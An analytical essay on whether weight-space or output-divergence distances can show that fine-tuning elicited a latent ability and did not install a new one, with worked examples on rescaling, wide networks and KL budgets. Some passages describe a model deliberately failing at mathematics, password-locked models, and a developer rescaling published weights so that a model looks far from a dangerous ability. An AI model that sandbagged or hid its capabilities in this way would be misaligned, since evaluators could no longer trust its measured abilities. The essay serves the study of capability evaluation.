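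Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, writes that symmetries make distance in the raw parameter space "difficult to interpret". He rebuilds a theory of flatness on the merged space, where all equivalent versions of a network are one point. Part of his argument also relies on a chosen version of each network. He assumes a fixed metric (a rule for lengths) on the merged space but does not specify which one, so merging the equivalent versions does not determine how far apart the merged points are.

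One can also measure changes in quantities that rescaling cannot affect. In the two-weight network, this quantity is the product w₁w₂, which goes from 1 to 2 when the output doubles, whichever setting one starts from. In attention, it is W_QᵀW_K. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* notes that the rank of this product is at most the width of the head, so a search over products must enforce that limit. A distance between products is also only partly a weight-space distance, because the product describes what the head computes but not how that computation is split between W_Q and W_K.

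### The same point in other coordinates

Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) offer what looks like a general answer in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*. They attribute the inconsistencies to leaving out the metric when changing coordinates. A metric is a matrix G that gives a small step v the squared length vᵀGv. For Euclidean length, G is the identity matrix, so it is easy to forget.

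Suppose someone describes the two-weight network by ψ₁ = 10w₁ and ψ₂ = w₂/10 instead of w₁ and w₂. This is like changing from metres to feet, except that each axis has its own conversion factor. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the new coordinates with respect to the old ones. A step v becomes Jv, and Kristiadi and colleagues insist that the metric must become J⁻ᵀGJ⁻¹. The factors then cancel:

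(Jv)ᵀ(J⁻ᵀGJ⁻¹)(Jv) = vᵀGv.

In the example, J has 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal, so the new metric has 0.01 and 100 on its diagonal. The step from (1, 1) to (1.41, 1.41) is (0.414, 0.414) in the old coordinates and (4.14, 0.0414) in the new ones. Its squared length under the new metric is 0.01 × 17.16 + 100 × 0.00172 ≈ 0.343, so its length is 0.59, the same as in the old coordinates.

This solves the problem of changes of coordinates, which Dinh and colleagues had also raised. They observed that changing a network's coordinates can make its sharp minima look flat, and that common training techniques already use such changes, such as weight normalization, which stores a weight vector's length and direction separately. Converting the metric along with the weights keeps all lengths the same.

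Converting the metric along with the coordinates does not make the balanced and lopsided settings equivalent, though. In the new coordinates, the balanced network has the numbers (10, 0.1), the same as the lopsided network in the old coordinates, and the formula for the output is unchanged because the factors of ten cancel. But the metrics differ. For the redescribed balanced network, the metric is the matrix with 0.01 and 100, and doubling the output still takes a move of at least 0.59. For the lopsided network, it is the identity, and doubling takes a move of at least 0.10. A correct conversion preserves both distances, so they still differ. Kristiadi and colleagues distinguish a change of coordinates, which describes the same point with different numbers, from a symmetry, which relates two different points in the same space. They leave symmetry to future work.

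Their analysis shows that a solution would need a metric that varies across weight space to compensate for the rescaling. If the metric is the identity at (1, 1), it must have 0.01 and 100 on its diagonal at (10, 0.1). Dividing each weight's change by the weight itself gives one such metric, and measuring the change in the network's outputs gives another.

### The Fisher metric

The Fisher metric measures the length of a small weight change by how much it changes the network's output probabilities. Let p(y) be the probability that the network assigns to output y, and let s be the gradient of ln p(y) with respect to the weights. The Fisher matrix F is the average of ssᵀ over the reference data and over outputs drawn from the network's own probabilities.

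Its link to KL divergence takes a few lines. For a small change Δ in the weights,

ln p_new(y) ≈ ln p_old(y) + Δᵀs + ½ΔᵀHΔ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of ln p(y). The divergence KL(old‖new) is the average of ln p_old(y) − ln p_new(y) over outputs drawn from the old network. The average of s is zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and a gain for some outputs is a loss for others. Differentiating that fact once more shows that the average of H is −F. What remains is

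KL ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ.

Swapping the two distributions affects only terms of third order and higher, so for small changes the direction of the divergence stops mattering.

To apply this to the two-weight network, let its output be the mean of a Gaussian distribution with variance 1, and use the single reference input x = 1. The mean is then w₁w₂, and the formula reduces to

½ΔᵀFΔ = ½(w₂Δ₁ + w₁Δ₂)².

The expression in brackets is the change in the output to first order. From the balanced setting, the shortest step that doubles the output to first order is (0.5, 0.5), with a Fisher penalty of ½(0.5 + 0.5)² = ½. From the lopsided setting, it is almost exactly (0, 0.1), with a penalty of ½(10 × 0.1)² = ½. The penalties are equal, although the Euclidean lengths of the steps are 0.71 and 0.10. Moving from one equivalent setting towards another has no penalty to first order, because w₁ goes up as w₂ goes down,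 which keeps the bracket at zero.

The Fisher metric passes the test that Euclidean distance failed because it measures changes in the output. It does so only locally, since F describes the network at the starting point. The step (0.5, 0.5) from the balanced setting gives an output of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and the true KL divergence is 0.78 nats, not the 0.5 that the Fisher metric estimates. The settings (1, 2) and (1.41, 1.41) both double the output and are both truly 0.5 nats from the balanced setting, but their Fisher estimates are 0.50 and 0.34. Computing the divergence between the outputs directly avoids this error for changes of any size.

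The metric also depends on the reference data. If the only reference input were x = −1, the relu would be off and the output would be zero for every positive w₁, so every small change would have a distance of zero.

F is also not a true metric for networks with more weights than they need. Kristiadi and colleagues note that it is singular for these networks, so some directions have length zero. This suits the minimal-modification criterion, because moving between equivalent settings should count as no change, but it is a problem for methods that need the inverse of F. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, measure curvature relative to F and present the result as an answer to Dinh and colleagues. Their definition uses the inverse, and they assume that every direction has positive length near a minimum. Exact rescaling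 symmetries violate that assumption, so their proof does not cover the rescaled networks that Dinh and colleagues raised.

In practice, people add a small constant to the diagonal of F, which makes it invertible but brings back the dependence on scaling. With a constant of 1, raising w₂ to double the output gives a measured change of 1.00 from the balanced setting and about 0.51 from the lopsided one. The full matrix is also too large to store, since it has 10¹⁸ entries for a network with a billion weights. Ahmed and colleagues keep only the diagonal and acknowledge that this estimate is only approximately invariant. A diagonal estimate ignores how weights act together. At the balanced setting, raising w₁ by 1% and lowering w₂ by 1% leaves the output the same to first order. The full matrix gives a measured change of zero, while the diagonal gives 0.0001.

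### Whether training produces lopsided networks

Plain weight distance also has a practical defence, because training does not bring a network to (10, 0.1) by accident. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) supports this with a short proof that if a continuous family of transformations leaves the loss unchanged, the gradient of the loss is perpendicular to the direction in which those transformations move the weights. In a small attention model, the share of the gradient along such a direction was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error, compared with 0.35 when random numbers replaced the gradient.

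In the two-weight network, rescaling moves the weights in the direction (w₁, −w₂). The gradient is perpendicular to this direction, so gradient descent in very small steps keeps w₁² − w₂² constant. This value is 0 at the balanced setting and 99.99 at the lopsided one, so training this way can't move the network from one to the other. An evaluator comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version can therefore expect both to have roughly the same scaling. The distances 0.59 and 0.10 are measured from different starting points, and the evaluator has only one of them.

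Real training takes larger steps, which can make the scaling drift. For example, where normalization cancels the length of a weight vector, each gradient step is perpendicular to the vector and so makes it slightly longer. After 100 such steps of length 0.1, a vector of length 1 has grown to length 1.41. The proof also does not apply directly to popular optimisers such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so does not follow the gradient exactly. These effects are small compared with a factor of ten between layers, and the defence seems sound for a single model that its developers trained in the usual way.

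Weight-space distance is less reliable for comparisons between models. Training leaves a lopsided network lopsided for the same reason that it leaves a balanced one balanced, so differences in how developers initialise their networks can survive training. A limit on weight change that separates latent abilities from new ones in one family of models may therefore be wrong for another. People also rescale networks on purpose. Dinh and colleagues mention methods that move a network to an equivalent set of weights with better-behaved curvature so that it trains more easily, and engineers rescale weights to make them easier to store in fewer bits. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* reports that after a large rescaling, the gradients can be so large that further training moves the network to a different function.

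The defence fails when someone has a reason to choose a particular scaling. A developer who wants a model to look far from a dangerous ability can publish the rescaled version that is farthest from it, and anyone who downloads the weights can rescale them again before fine-tuning. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) found in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that function-preserving rescaling can change which of two models relearns faster.

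## Wide random networks with new functions close by

Even without rescaling, a small change to the weights can give a wide enough network an entirely new function. Amari (2020), in *Any Target Function Exists in a Neighborhood*, proves that, with high probability, some setting of the weights very close to such a network's random initial weights produces the outputs that the target task requires.

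The theorem covers networks with any number of layers, p neurons in each layer and a single output. The target is a list of n inputs, each paired with a desired output. The inputs are random, all inputs and outputs lie within fixed bounds, and n stays constant as p grows. Each initial weight is drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1/p. The size of the "neighbourhood" is measured by Euclidean distance in weight space, and its radius shrinks to zero as p grows. The required change to the output weights has a length of order 1/√p, while the output weights themselves have a length of about 1 at any width. "High probability" means a probability that approaches 1 as p grows.

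Amari's theorem raises a separate objection from rescaling, which concerned the invariance test. The theorem bears on the requirement that a distance be large when fine-tuning installs an ability. An untrained network has no latent abilities, so anything it can do after the change must be new. Choosing a balanced version of every network would not remove the objection, because the theorem doesn't depend on unusual scaling.

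### One hidden layer, step by step

Take a network with one hidden layer of p units,

f(x) = p^(−1/2) Σ vᵢφᵢ(x),

where φᵢ(x) is the output of hidden unit i and vᵢ is its output weight. Each vᵢ starts as a Gaussian random number with variance 1, so the vector v has a length of about √p. The factor p^(−1/2) keeps the output at a moderate size, since a sum of p random terms grows like √p. As in the simplest case of Amari's proof, freeze the hidden units and train only v.

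Let y be the list of n changes wanted in the outputs, and let Φ be the n × p matrix with entries φᵢ(xₛ)/√p. A change Δ in the output weights must then satisfy ΦΔ = y. With more weights than points there are many solutions, and the shortest is

Δ = ΦᵀK⁻¹y, where K = ΦΦᵀ.

Its squared length is yᵀK⁻¹ΦΦᵀK⁻¹y = yᵀK⁻¹y.

Each entry of K is an average, over the hidden units, of the product of a unit's outputs on two of the inputs. This average converges as the number of units grows, so the length of the change, √(yᵀK⁻¹y), hardly depends on p once p is large. The length of v, however, keeps growing. If yᵀK⁻¹y = 25, the change has length 5, which is 5% of the length of v at p = 10⁴, where v has length 100, and 0.05% at p = 10⁸, where v has length 10,000.

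Suppose there is a single input, every hidden unit outputs 1 on it, and the network's output has to rise by 5. Moving each output weight by 0.05 is enough at width 10⁴, because each move adds 0.0005 to the output and the 10,000 moves together add 5.

Amari also gives a geometric explanation. The n points constrain the output weights in only n of their p directions. If we scale v to length 1, its component in those n directions has a length of only about √(n/p), which is 0.05 for 25 points and a width of 10⁴. The weight vectors that fit the data also need only a short component there, so a small change to v within those n directions is enough to fit the data, and its components in the other p − n directions can stay the same.

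Much the same calculation works when the hidden weights also move, because the change is small enough for a linear approximation. The relative change is even smaller in the middle layers of a deep network. A p × p matrix of weights with variance 1 has length p, so a change of length 5 in one such layer is only 0.05% at a width of 10⁴. Lee, Xiao and colleagues measured this in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019), using networks with three hidden layers trained on 128 images of handwritten digits. The relative change fell as 1/√p in the input and output weights and as 1/p in the middle layers.

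### Moving the width factor into the weights

An absolute distance of 5 at every width may look like a reason to prefer the plain norm to the relative one. But it depends on writing the factor p^(−1/2) outside the weights. If we define aᵢ = vᵢ/√p, the same network becomes

f(x) = Σ aᵢφᵢ(x).

The new weights have a length of about 1, and the change needed to fit the points is also √p times shorter.

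| Width p | Distance, factor outside the weights | Distance, factor inside the weights | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 5 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 10⁶ | 5 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 10⁸ | 5 | 0.0005 | 0.05% |

With a budget of d = 1, all of these networks have the ability under one convention and none have it under the other. The standard convention includes the factor in the weights, while much of the theory of wide networks keeps it outside them. The second convention is called the "NTK parameterization", after the neural tangent kernel, which is the general version of K. Amari uses the standard convention and says the other gives "the same result", which is true of the relative change but not of the absolute distance. Converting the metric along with the coordinates, as Kristiadi and colleagues recommend, would make the two conventions agree, but someone would still have to choose the convention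 in which distance is the ordinary Euclidean length.

The convention also affects how much training changes each layer. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) shows that in a wide two-layer network, implicit bias (the tendency of training to favour some solutions over others) depends on the parameterization. With the factor inside, gradient descent mainly changes the output weights, whereas with the factor outside it changes both layers by comparable amounts. Lee and colleagues point out that giving each layer a learning rate suited to the width removes this difference.

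The relative norm does not depend on where the factor is placed, but it falls to zero as the width grows. So for any fixed percentage budget and any fixed list of answers, a wide enough untrained network can be made to give those answers by changing its weights within the budget. Counting trained weights, as in the few-weights experiments, avoids this problem because fitting n arbitrary points takes about n trained output weights at any width.

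### Lazy training

In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) call training "lazy" when a network learns but behaves throughout like its linear approximation around its initial weights. The network's outputs change enough to fit the data even though its weights hardly move relative to their size.

They argue that the cause is the model's scale, not its width as such. Suppose we subtract a network's initial output, so that it starts at zero, and multiply what remains by α. The weights then have to move only about 1/α as far. With α = 1,000, a change of 5 in the final output requires a change of only 0.005 before the multiplication. A large α therefore makes nearly any model lazy, whatever its width. The starting function is zero for every α, so two models can begin with identical outputs and still need weight changes of very different sizes.

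In the one-layer network, the factor p^(−1/2) produces laziness as the width grows, and replacing it with 1/p prevents this. With 1/p, fitting the same list y takes a change of length 5√p in weights of length √p, a relative change of 500% at every width. With p^(−1/2), the relative change at p = 10⁸ is 0.05%. Neither network had the ability before training, and they differ only in how large their initial outputs were.

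### Effects on other inputs

A small weight norm might still be useful if it at least kept the rest of the network's behaviour intact. Success after a small change would then be good evidence about the original model, since little else about the model would have changed. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove that fine-tuning on a few examples can change outputs elsewhere however short the move. They define spillover as half the average squared change in the outputs on a separate set of evaluation inputs. If we leave out the scale factor on the outputs, their theorem is

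spillover ≥ c(γ‖r₀‖/σ)²,

where c is a constant. Here ‖r₀‖ is the size of the errors that fine-tuning has to remove, and σ is the most that a unit move in the weights can change the outputs on the fine-tuning examples. The overlap γ concerns the directions in weight space that the gradients at those examples span. It is a lower limit on how much a unit move in any of these directions changes the evaluation outputs (as a root mean square).

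A linear model f(x) = θ·x with two weights shows how this works. Suppose the output for the input (1, 0) has to rise by 1. Gradient descent moves θ by (1, 0), and the output for the evaluation input (0.6, 0.8) rises by 0.6, so the spillover is 0.18. Now multiply all the inputs by 100. A move of (0.01, 0) now fits the example, but the output for (60, 80) still rises by 0.6. The move is 100 times shorter and the spillover is the same, because γ and σ are both 100 times larger. If the evaluation input were (0, 1) instead, the overlap would be zero and the output there would not change.

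The theorem assumes squared loss and gradient descent that fits the examples completely. It also assumes lazy training, far fewer examples than weights, gradients that vary smoothly with the weights, and fine-tuning examples whose gradients point in clearly different directions. Because γ depends on the direction with the least effect, the bound weakens as the number of examples grows.

Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic data with small models, including one with a single attention layer followed by a small fully connected network. They fine-tuned on 32 examples from one population of inputs and measured spillover on another. The attention model's average spillover rose from about 0.006 when the populations shared none of their main directions to 0.149 when they shared all of them. In a run with 100 examples, penalizing distance from the original weights kept the fine-tuned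 weights much closer to them, but spillover remained large where the overlap was high. They acknowledge that fine-tuning real language models needs more detailed study. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation*, presented at ICML in 2026, similarly reports that when models are fine-tuned on narrow tasks, weight changes of comparable Euclidean length can have very different effects on broad capabilities.

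A small weight-space distance between θ and θ′ therefore does not show that they are nearly the same model. To support that claim, an evaluator has to compare their outputs, including on inputs unrelated to the fine-tuning.

### Fitting points and learning abilities

One reply to the theorem is that fitting n points is not a general ability. A network could fit 5,000 translated sentences and fail on the next one, and the minimal-modification criterion already requires a score on new questions. Amari does not analyse performance on new inputs, despite the phrase "any target function" in his title. His argument also fails when n exceeds roughly √p, so 5,000 points would need a width of about 25 million. Suppose each output must change by 1 and K is the identity matrix. The change in the output weights then has length √5,000 ≈ 71, which is 1.4% of their original length at a width of 25 million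 but 71% at a width of 10⁴.

*Approximation power of random neural networks* (Bailey, Ji and colleagues, 2019) shows that vanishingly small corrections to random Gaussian weights are enough for a network to approximate any continuous function across a whole bounded region, with a small average squared error. The network size in the paper's bound grows as (d/δ)^O(d), where d is the number of inputs and δ is the distance over which the function stays nearly constant. For ten inputs and δ = 0.1, this is 10²⁰ even if the exponent is just d, which is far too large to build.

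Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) prove in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* that the weights move far less when the network learns a simple function. They train the hidden layer of a wide relu network and keep the output weights fixed. The total movement is at most √(yᵀH⁻¹y), where H takes the place of K, plus terms that become negligible if the initial weights are small and the network is wide enough. If the target is a linear function β·x with β of length 1, this square root is at most 3, regardless of the number of examples or the network's width.

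The trained network also does well on new inputs. The main term in their bound on the test error is √(2yᵀH⁻¹y/n), which is at most 0.04 for this target with 10,000 examples. A wide random network can therefore gain a simple but general ability from a change that is tiny relative to its weights. Distinguishing points from abilities answers objections to the norm criterion based on long arbitrary lists and complicated functions, but not those based on simple new skills.

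In the same work, Arora and colleagues computed the norm for pairs of classes from two image datasets, replacing more and more of the true labels with random ones. Both the norm and the test error rose with the share of random labels. This gives some support to the idea that, within one network and one parameterization, a longer required move indicates a target that suits the network's existing features less well. But a linear function suits the features of a random network, so a short move does not show that earlier training produced the ability.

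### Real networks and learned features

Real networks have finite width, and those that perform well learn new features instead of relying on the ones they start with. Chizat and colleagues compared normal and lazy training on CIFAR-10, using widened versions of two standard image networks. VGG-11 reached 89.7% accuracy with normal training and 61.7% with lazy training, and ResNet reached 91.0% and 56.7%. Two older methods that do not learn features scored 82% and 84%. They conclude that wide networks that perform well are "far from this asymptotic behavior".

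Lee and colleagues are more optimistic about the linear approximation. They found that it closely matched the training of several networks of practical size, including one with 1,024 channels per layer trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The match improved with width and worsened with more data. They accept that some layers of modern networks may be far from the linear regime. The two sets of results are compatible, since a network can follow its linear approximation closely without being the best network one could train.

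This limits how far the theorem applies to language models. If a high score on a complicated task requires new features, small relative changes to a random network may never achieve it, and the norm criterion would correctly classify the network as lacking the ability. But the classification depends heavily on the pass mark. Lazy training raised an untrained VGG-11's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 10%, the rate for guessing, to 61.7% while its weights hardly moved. With a pass mark of 60%, the untrained network would already count as able to recognise the pictures under the criterion.

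Fine-tuning may also be lazier than training from scratch, because a pretrained network already has many useful features. Awasthi and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a few examples moved the weights only a limited distance. A new skill that combines existing features could then be close to the pretrained network, even if it would be far from a random one. The infinite-width theorems don't establish how common such skills are in a particular language model.

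### Using an untrained network as a yardstick

An evaluator could also set the budget by comparison with an untrained network of the same size and parameterization. Suppose the pretrained network needs a change of length 0.5 to pass and the untrained one needs 5. If both networks have weights of length √p, the relative changes are 0.5% and 5% at a width of 10⁴, and 0.005% and 0.05% at 10⁸. The ratio is ten at both widths, and it stays ten if the factor p^(−1/2) moves into the weights. Using the ratio removes the dependence on width and gives the evaluator a reason to choose one budget over another.

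An untrained network has learned no skills, including reading. Teaching it the invented language would mean teaching it English as well, so a pretrained model would probably need a much smaller change even though the invented language is new to both. A ratio of ten would therefore show that pretraining helped with the task, but not that the model learned the ability in pretraining. A fairer comparison would use a model with the same training except for the skill being tested. Researchers can make such pairs on a small scale, as Donoway and colleagues did when they taught a model a skill beforehand, but retraining a large language model for every skill would be very expensive.

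The comparison also needs a lower bound on how far the untrained network would have to move, and training runs cannot give one. In the lazy regime, √(yᵀK⁻¹y) estimates the smallest sufficient change without a search, at least for a fixed list of target outputs. No such formula is available outside that regime. Pretraining can also change a network's scaling, so part of the ratio may come from the scaling rather than from anything the network learned.

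## Limiting how far outputs may drift

Because weight-space distance is a poor guide to changes in behaviour, one could limit the change in outputs instead of the change in weights. The minimal-modification criterion then accepts any θ′, however far from θ, as long as the outputs of the two networks differ by no more than d.

Dhawan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance*, write this distance as

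D(θ, θ′) = average over inputs x of ρ(f(x, θ), f(x, θ′)),

where f(x, θ) is the network's output and ρ measures how far apart two outputs are. An earlier definition, in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (2018), uses the squared difference for ρ and averages it over real data instead of over every possible input. For networks that output probabilities, the natural choice is KL divergence, which the Fisher metric approximates when the change is small.

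This distance passes the invariance test. Rescaling a network changes neither its outputs nor the set of functions that its architecture can compute, so the distance is always the same for the balanced and lopsided networks. Placing the width factor inside or outside the weights doesn't change the distance either.

### Unrelated inputs or the task itself

The average must be taken over a set of inputs, and people who say that a fine-tuned model stayed close to the original might have either of two quite different sets in mind.

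In this section, reference-data divergence compares the original and changed models' outputs on inputs unrelated to the target task, such as ordinary web text. The reasoning is that if the changed model still behaves like the original outside the task, the two are nearly the same model, so the changed model's success on the task is evidence about the original. Target-task divergence compares their outputs on the task's questions, and the argument is that if the answers had to change only a little, the original was already close to giving the right ones.

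Either divergence can be large while the other is zero. If a network learns to translate the invented language and nothing else changes, its divergence is zero on the reference data and large on the target task. If fine-tuning instead gives a model a formal tone but doesn't change its answers to a multiple-choice test, its divergence is large on the reference data and zero on the target task.

Existing uses of the two distances give a first reason for caution. Dhawan and colleagues use reference-data divergence in continual learning, where a network learns one task after another. They penalise changes in its outputs on data from earlier tasks so that it can learn a new task without losing the old ones. Because the penalty is meant to allow new abilities, a small divergence is hardly evidence that an ability is old. Target-task divergence is more familiar from reinforcement learning on language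 models, where developers commonly penalise the model for departing from its original answers to the training prompts.

### Tokens, answers and direction

A language model writes its answer token by token, so one can average the divergence over tokens or sum it over the whole answer. Suppose fine-tuning produces a divergence of 3.8 nats at the token that decides between two answers and none at the other 199 tokens of the response. The total is 3.8 nats, and the average is 0.019 nats per token. If the model padded its response to 2,000 tokens, the average would fall to 0.0019, although the same decision had changed. Because scores are calculated over answers, the total suits the criterion better. However, it also includes harmless changes of wording, so a shift of 0.05 nats at each of 200 tokens adds up to 10 nats.

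Averages per token are also hard to compare across texts. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured how often the top-ranked token changed in 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models. The number of changes was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, but the constant of proportionality varied fourfold across models and texts. In maths word problems, for example, most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence. A budget of 0.1 nats per token is therefore stricter on some texts than on others.

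Felicio recommends total variation for such comparisons, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities. It was close to the share of changed choices in all her tests, with a median ratio of 1.05. Her results cover compression, and she warns that fine-tuning needs to be checked separately.

The direction of KL divergence also matters. KL(new‖old) is large when the new model often gives answers that the old one almost never gave, and KL(old‖new) is large when the new model has nearly stopped giving answers that the old one often gave. On the target task, where the changes are meant to be large, the two directions can give opposite results.

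### Abilities that act on rare inputs

Suppose a change to the weights affects only inputs that make up one millionth of the reference data, and shifts the outputs there by 20 nats. That is enough to make an answer nearly certain when its old probability was about one in 500 million. The average over the reference data rises by

0.000001 × 20 = 0.00002 nats.

Moving one probability from 50% to 51% on every reference input would count ten times as much. An evaluator would probably not detect even the 0.00002, because a sample of 10,000 reference inputs has a 99% chance of containing none of the affected inputs.

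The invented language is one such case, because ordinary text contains none of its 5,000 made-up words. A network could therefore learn the whole language without changing its output on any reference input. Any network with room for the new behaviour alongside the old ones would then count as already having the ability, so the attribution would again be trivial.

By this measure, bringing out a latent ability can even be a larger change than teaching a new one. If a model deliberately fails at mathematics, fine-tuning it to stop failing changes its output on every maths question in the reference data. If these questions make up 1% of the data and each output shifts by 12 nats, the average shift is 0.12 nats, or 6,000 times the figure above. Any budget large enough to allow this change would also allow the model to learn the new language.

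Limiting the largest divergence instead of the average helps only if the sample contains an affected input. Adding the task's questions to the reference data would ensure that it does, but the result would then depend on the target-task divergence multiplied by the proportion of task questions in the data, a proportion that the evaluator sets.

A better defence is that training may also change behaviour it wasn't meant to change. Awasthi and colleagues proved that, in lazy training, fitting a few examples changes outputs elsewhere whenever the relevant gradients overlap. If installing an ability always disturbed other behaviour, drift on reference data would be a sign that an ability had been installed. Whether it does depends partly on how carefully someone installs the ability.

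### New commands in a small Transformer

In *WeightCode*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) tried to add abilities to trained networks while preserving the old ones. They had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, write programs that inspect a network and edit its weights without gradient training. One test case used SCAN, a set of artificial commands that each correspond to a fixed sequence of actions. They trained a small Transformer on commands in which "around" appeared only with "left", then tested it on commands containing "around right".

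Claude received SCAN's grammar and 64 old commands, and its program changed 25,056 weights. This raised the share of exactly correct answers on the new commands from 17.6% to 89.6% and lowered accuracy on old commands by 0.3 percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 100.0% on the new commands and lost 0.1 points on the old ones when Li and colleagues generated its training commands from the grammar and mixed in old commands. The 100.0% may be inflated, since the generated commands included some of the test commands.

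In a second SCAN experiment, the network had seen the word "jump" only on its own. A program that changed 257 weights raised its accuracy on commands combining "jump" with other words from 0.0% to 99.8%, without changing its accuracy on the old commands.

These losses are small partly because Li and colleagues kept a SCAN edit only if the network's net loss in a check was no more than 5 of 1,000 old commands. They applied the same rule to fine-tuning. This selection makes the evidence more relevant to the criterion, because anyone who wants to install an ability without visible drift can select in the same way.

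It is less clear how new the abilities were. According to Li and colleagues, their programs connect each new ability to computation that the network already performs. The "around right" program uses the difference between the network's internal representations of "right" and "left" to carry over what the network does for one to the other. The "jump" program moves the representation of "jump" to the average of those for "walk", "look" and "run". Arguably, the network could already combine commands and lacked only these connections.

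The experiment with a simulated robot comes closer to simply installing a new ability. The network controlling the robot could go to a named object but never used the action for picking one up. Claude's program built a detector for the named object out of unused units and connected it to that action. Success at picking up objects rose from 0.0% to 98.4%, while success on the old mission rose by 0.4 points. Old abilities survived almost intact both when the robot gained a new action and when the SCAN programs reused existing skills, so an evaluator cannot tell from the lack of damage which of the two has happened.

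In an image network, the program kept a change mostly to noisy inputs by turning little-used units into gates that correct for visual noise. The main gate opened on 99.5% of image patches with noise and 0.5% of those without. Accuracy rose by 32.7 points on noisy images and by 0.1 points on clean ones. Opening on 0.5% of clean patches is still far from affecting only one input in a million, although made-up words should be easier to recognise than noise.

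All these results are accuracies or success rates, which don't measure output divergence. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) makes this distinction for compressed models, treating accuracy as a measure of capability and KL divergence as a measure of distance. If the probability of a correct old answer falls from 99% to 60%, it is still the most likely answer, so accuracy stays the same, but KL(old‖new) is 0.46 nats. Felicio found that accuracy can also differ when divergence is the same. Two methods of removing weights from the same model each produced a divergence of 0.10 nats on maths problems, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8. The WeightCode results therefore make it plausible that people can install abilities with little divergence on reference data, but they don't quantify that divergence. The networks are also small, and Li and colleagues leave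 language models to future work.

### The cost of making an answer likely

Target-task divergence cannot miss the new behaviour, because it looks at the very questions on which the behaviour appears. Suppose the old model gives a correct answer with probability p, and fine-tuning has to raise this to q. If several answers are correct, p is their total probability. The smallest possible divergence is

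KL(new‖old) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The divergence is smallest when the new model multiplies the probability of every correct answer by q/p and that of every wrong answer by (1 − q)/(1 − p). Any other way of reaching q also changes the proportions among the correct answers or among the wrong ones, which increases the divergence.

From p = 0.01 to q = 0.9, this is 0.9 ln 90 + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.99) = 4.05 − 0.23, or about 3.8 nats. From one in a million it is 0.9 ln 900,000 + 0.1 ln 0.1, or about 12.1 nats. For small p, every further factor of ten adds 0.9 ln 10, which is 2.1 nats. Other measures behave differently:

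| Old probability of a correct answer | KL(new‖old) | KL(old‖new) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 1.76 | 1.76 | 0.80 |
| 1% | 3.82 | 2.22 | 0.89 |
| One in a million | 12.11 | 2.30 | 0.90 |

As an output's probability under the old model falls, KL(old‖new) and total variation level off. A budget slightly above the value for an output that had a 1% probability therefore also allows one that had a one-in-a-million probability, and in fact any output, however unlikely it was. Only KL(new‖old) keeps rising, so it is the measure to use if the criterion is meant to exclude any outputs.

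But such a limit excludes outputs that were unlikely under the old model. Suppose a password-locked model answers questions on a subject well with the password, but without it gives the right answer only once in a million attempts. Unlocking it takes 12.1 nats per question. A model with no knowledge of the subject that guesses on a four-option test starts at 25%, so raising it to 90% takes only 0.95 nats. For a model that translates each word of the invented language by picking at random from the 5,000 English words, the change takes 7.3 nats. Any limit high enough to allow unlocking the first model therefore also allows teaching the other two.

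Requiring the score to come from new questions does not help. The guessing model would have to learn the subject to pass, but some setting of its weights gives a network that has learned it, and that network's answers are still only 0.95 nats from the guessing model's on average.

With this distance, fine-tuning in effect no longer plays a part in the criterion. For a pass mark of 90% and a budget of 4 nats, the formula gives a minimum p of about 0.8%. If the questions are equally hard and the architecture can represent the required answers, the criterion reduces to whether the model already answers correctly at least 0.8% of the time. An evaluator could check that by sampling, but fine-tuning was introduced because sampling can miss what a model is able to do.

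The divergence also counts the same obstacle once for every question. Over 1,000 questions, the locked model's outputs change by a total of 12,100 nats, even if a single change, such as ignoring the missing password, unlocks all the answers. Donoway and colleagues' measure of absorbed information would count that change roughly once.

Target-task divergence still has a reasonable use when someone can only sample from the model. They need about a million attempts to get a one-in-a-million answer and must then recognise it, so an ability this unlikely is more or less absent for them. Someone who can fine-tune the weights may be able to bring it out with one short training run.

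### Reweighting by reward

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty makes the role of the old probabilities explicit. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, consider training that maximises

(average reward) − β · KL(new‖old),

where β sets how much reward is needed to justify a departure from the old model. Without the penalty, the best policy would be to give the highest-rewarded response every time. With it, the best new probability of a response y is

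p*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where p₀ is the old probability, r is the reward, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms to get r(y) = β ln(p*(y)/p₀(y)) + β ln Z, and put this into the objective. For any new model p the objective then equals β ln Z − β · KL(p‖p*), which is highest when p = p*. Korbak and colleagues read the result as Bayesian updating, with the old model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

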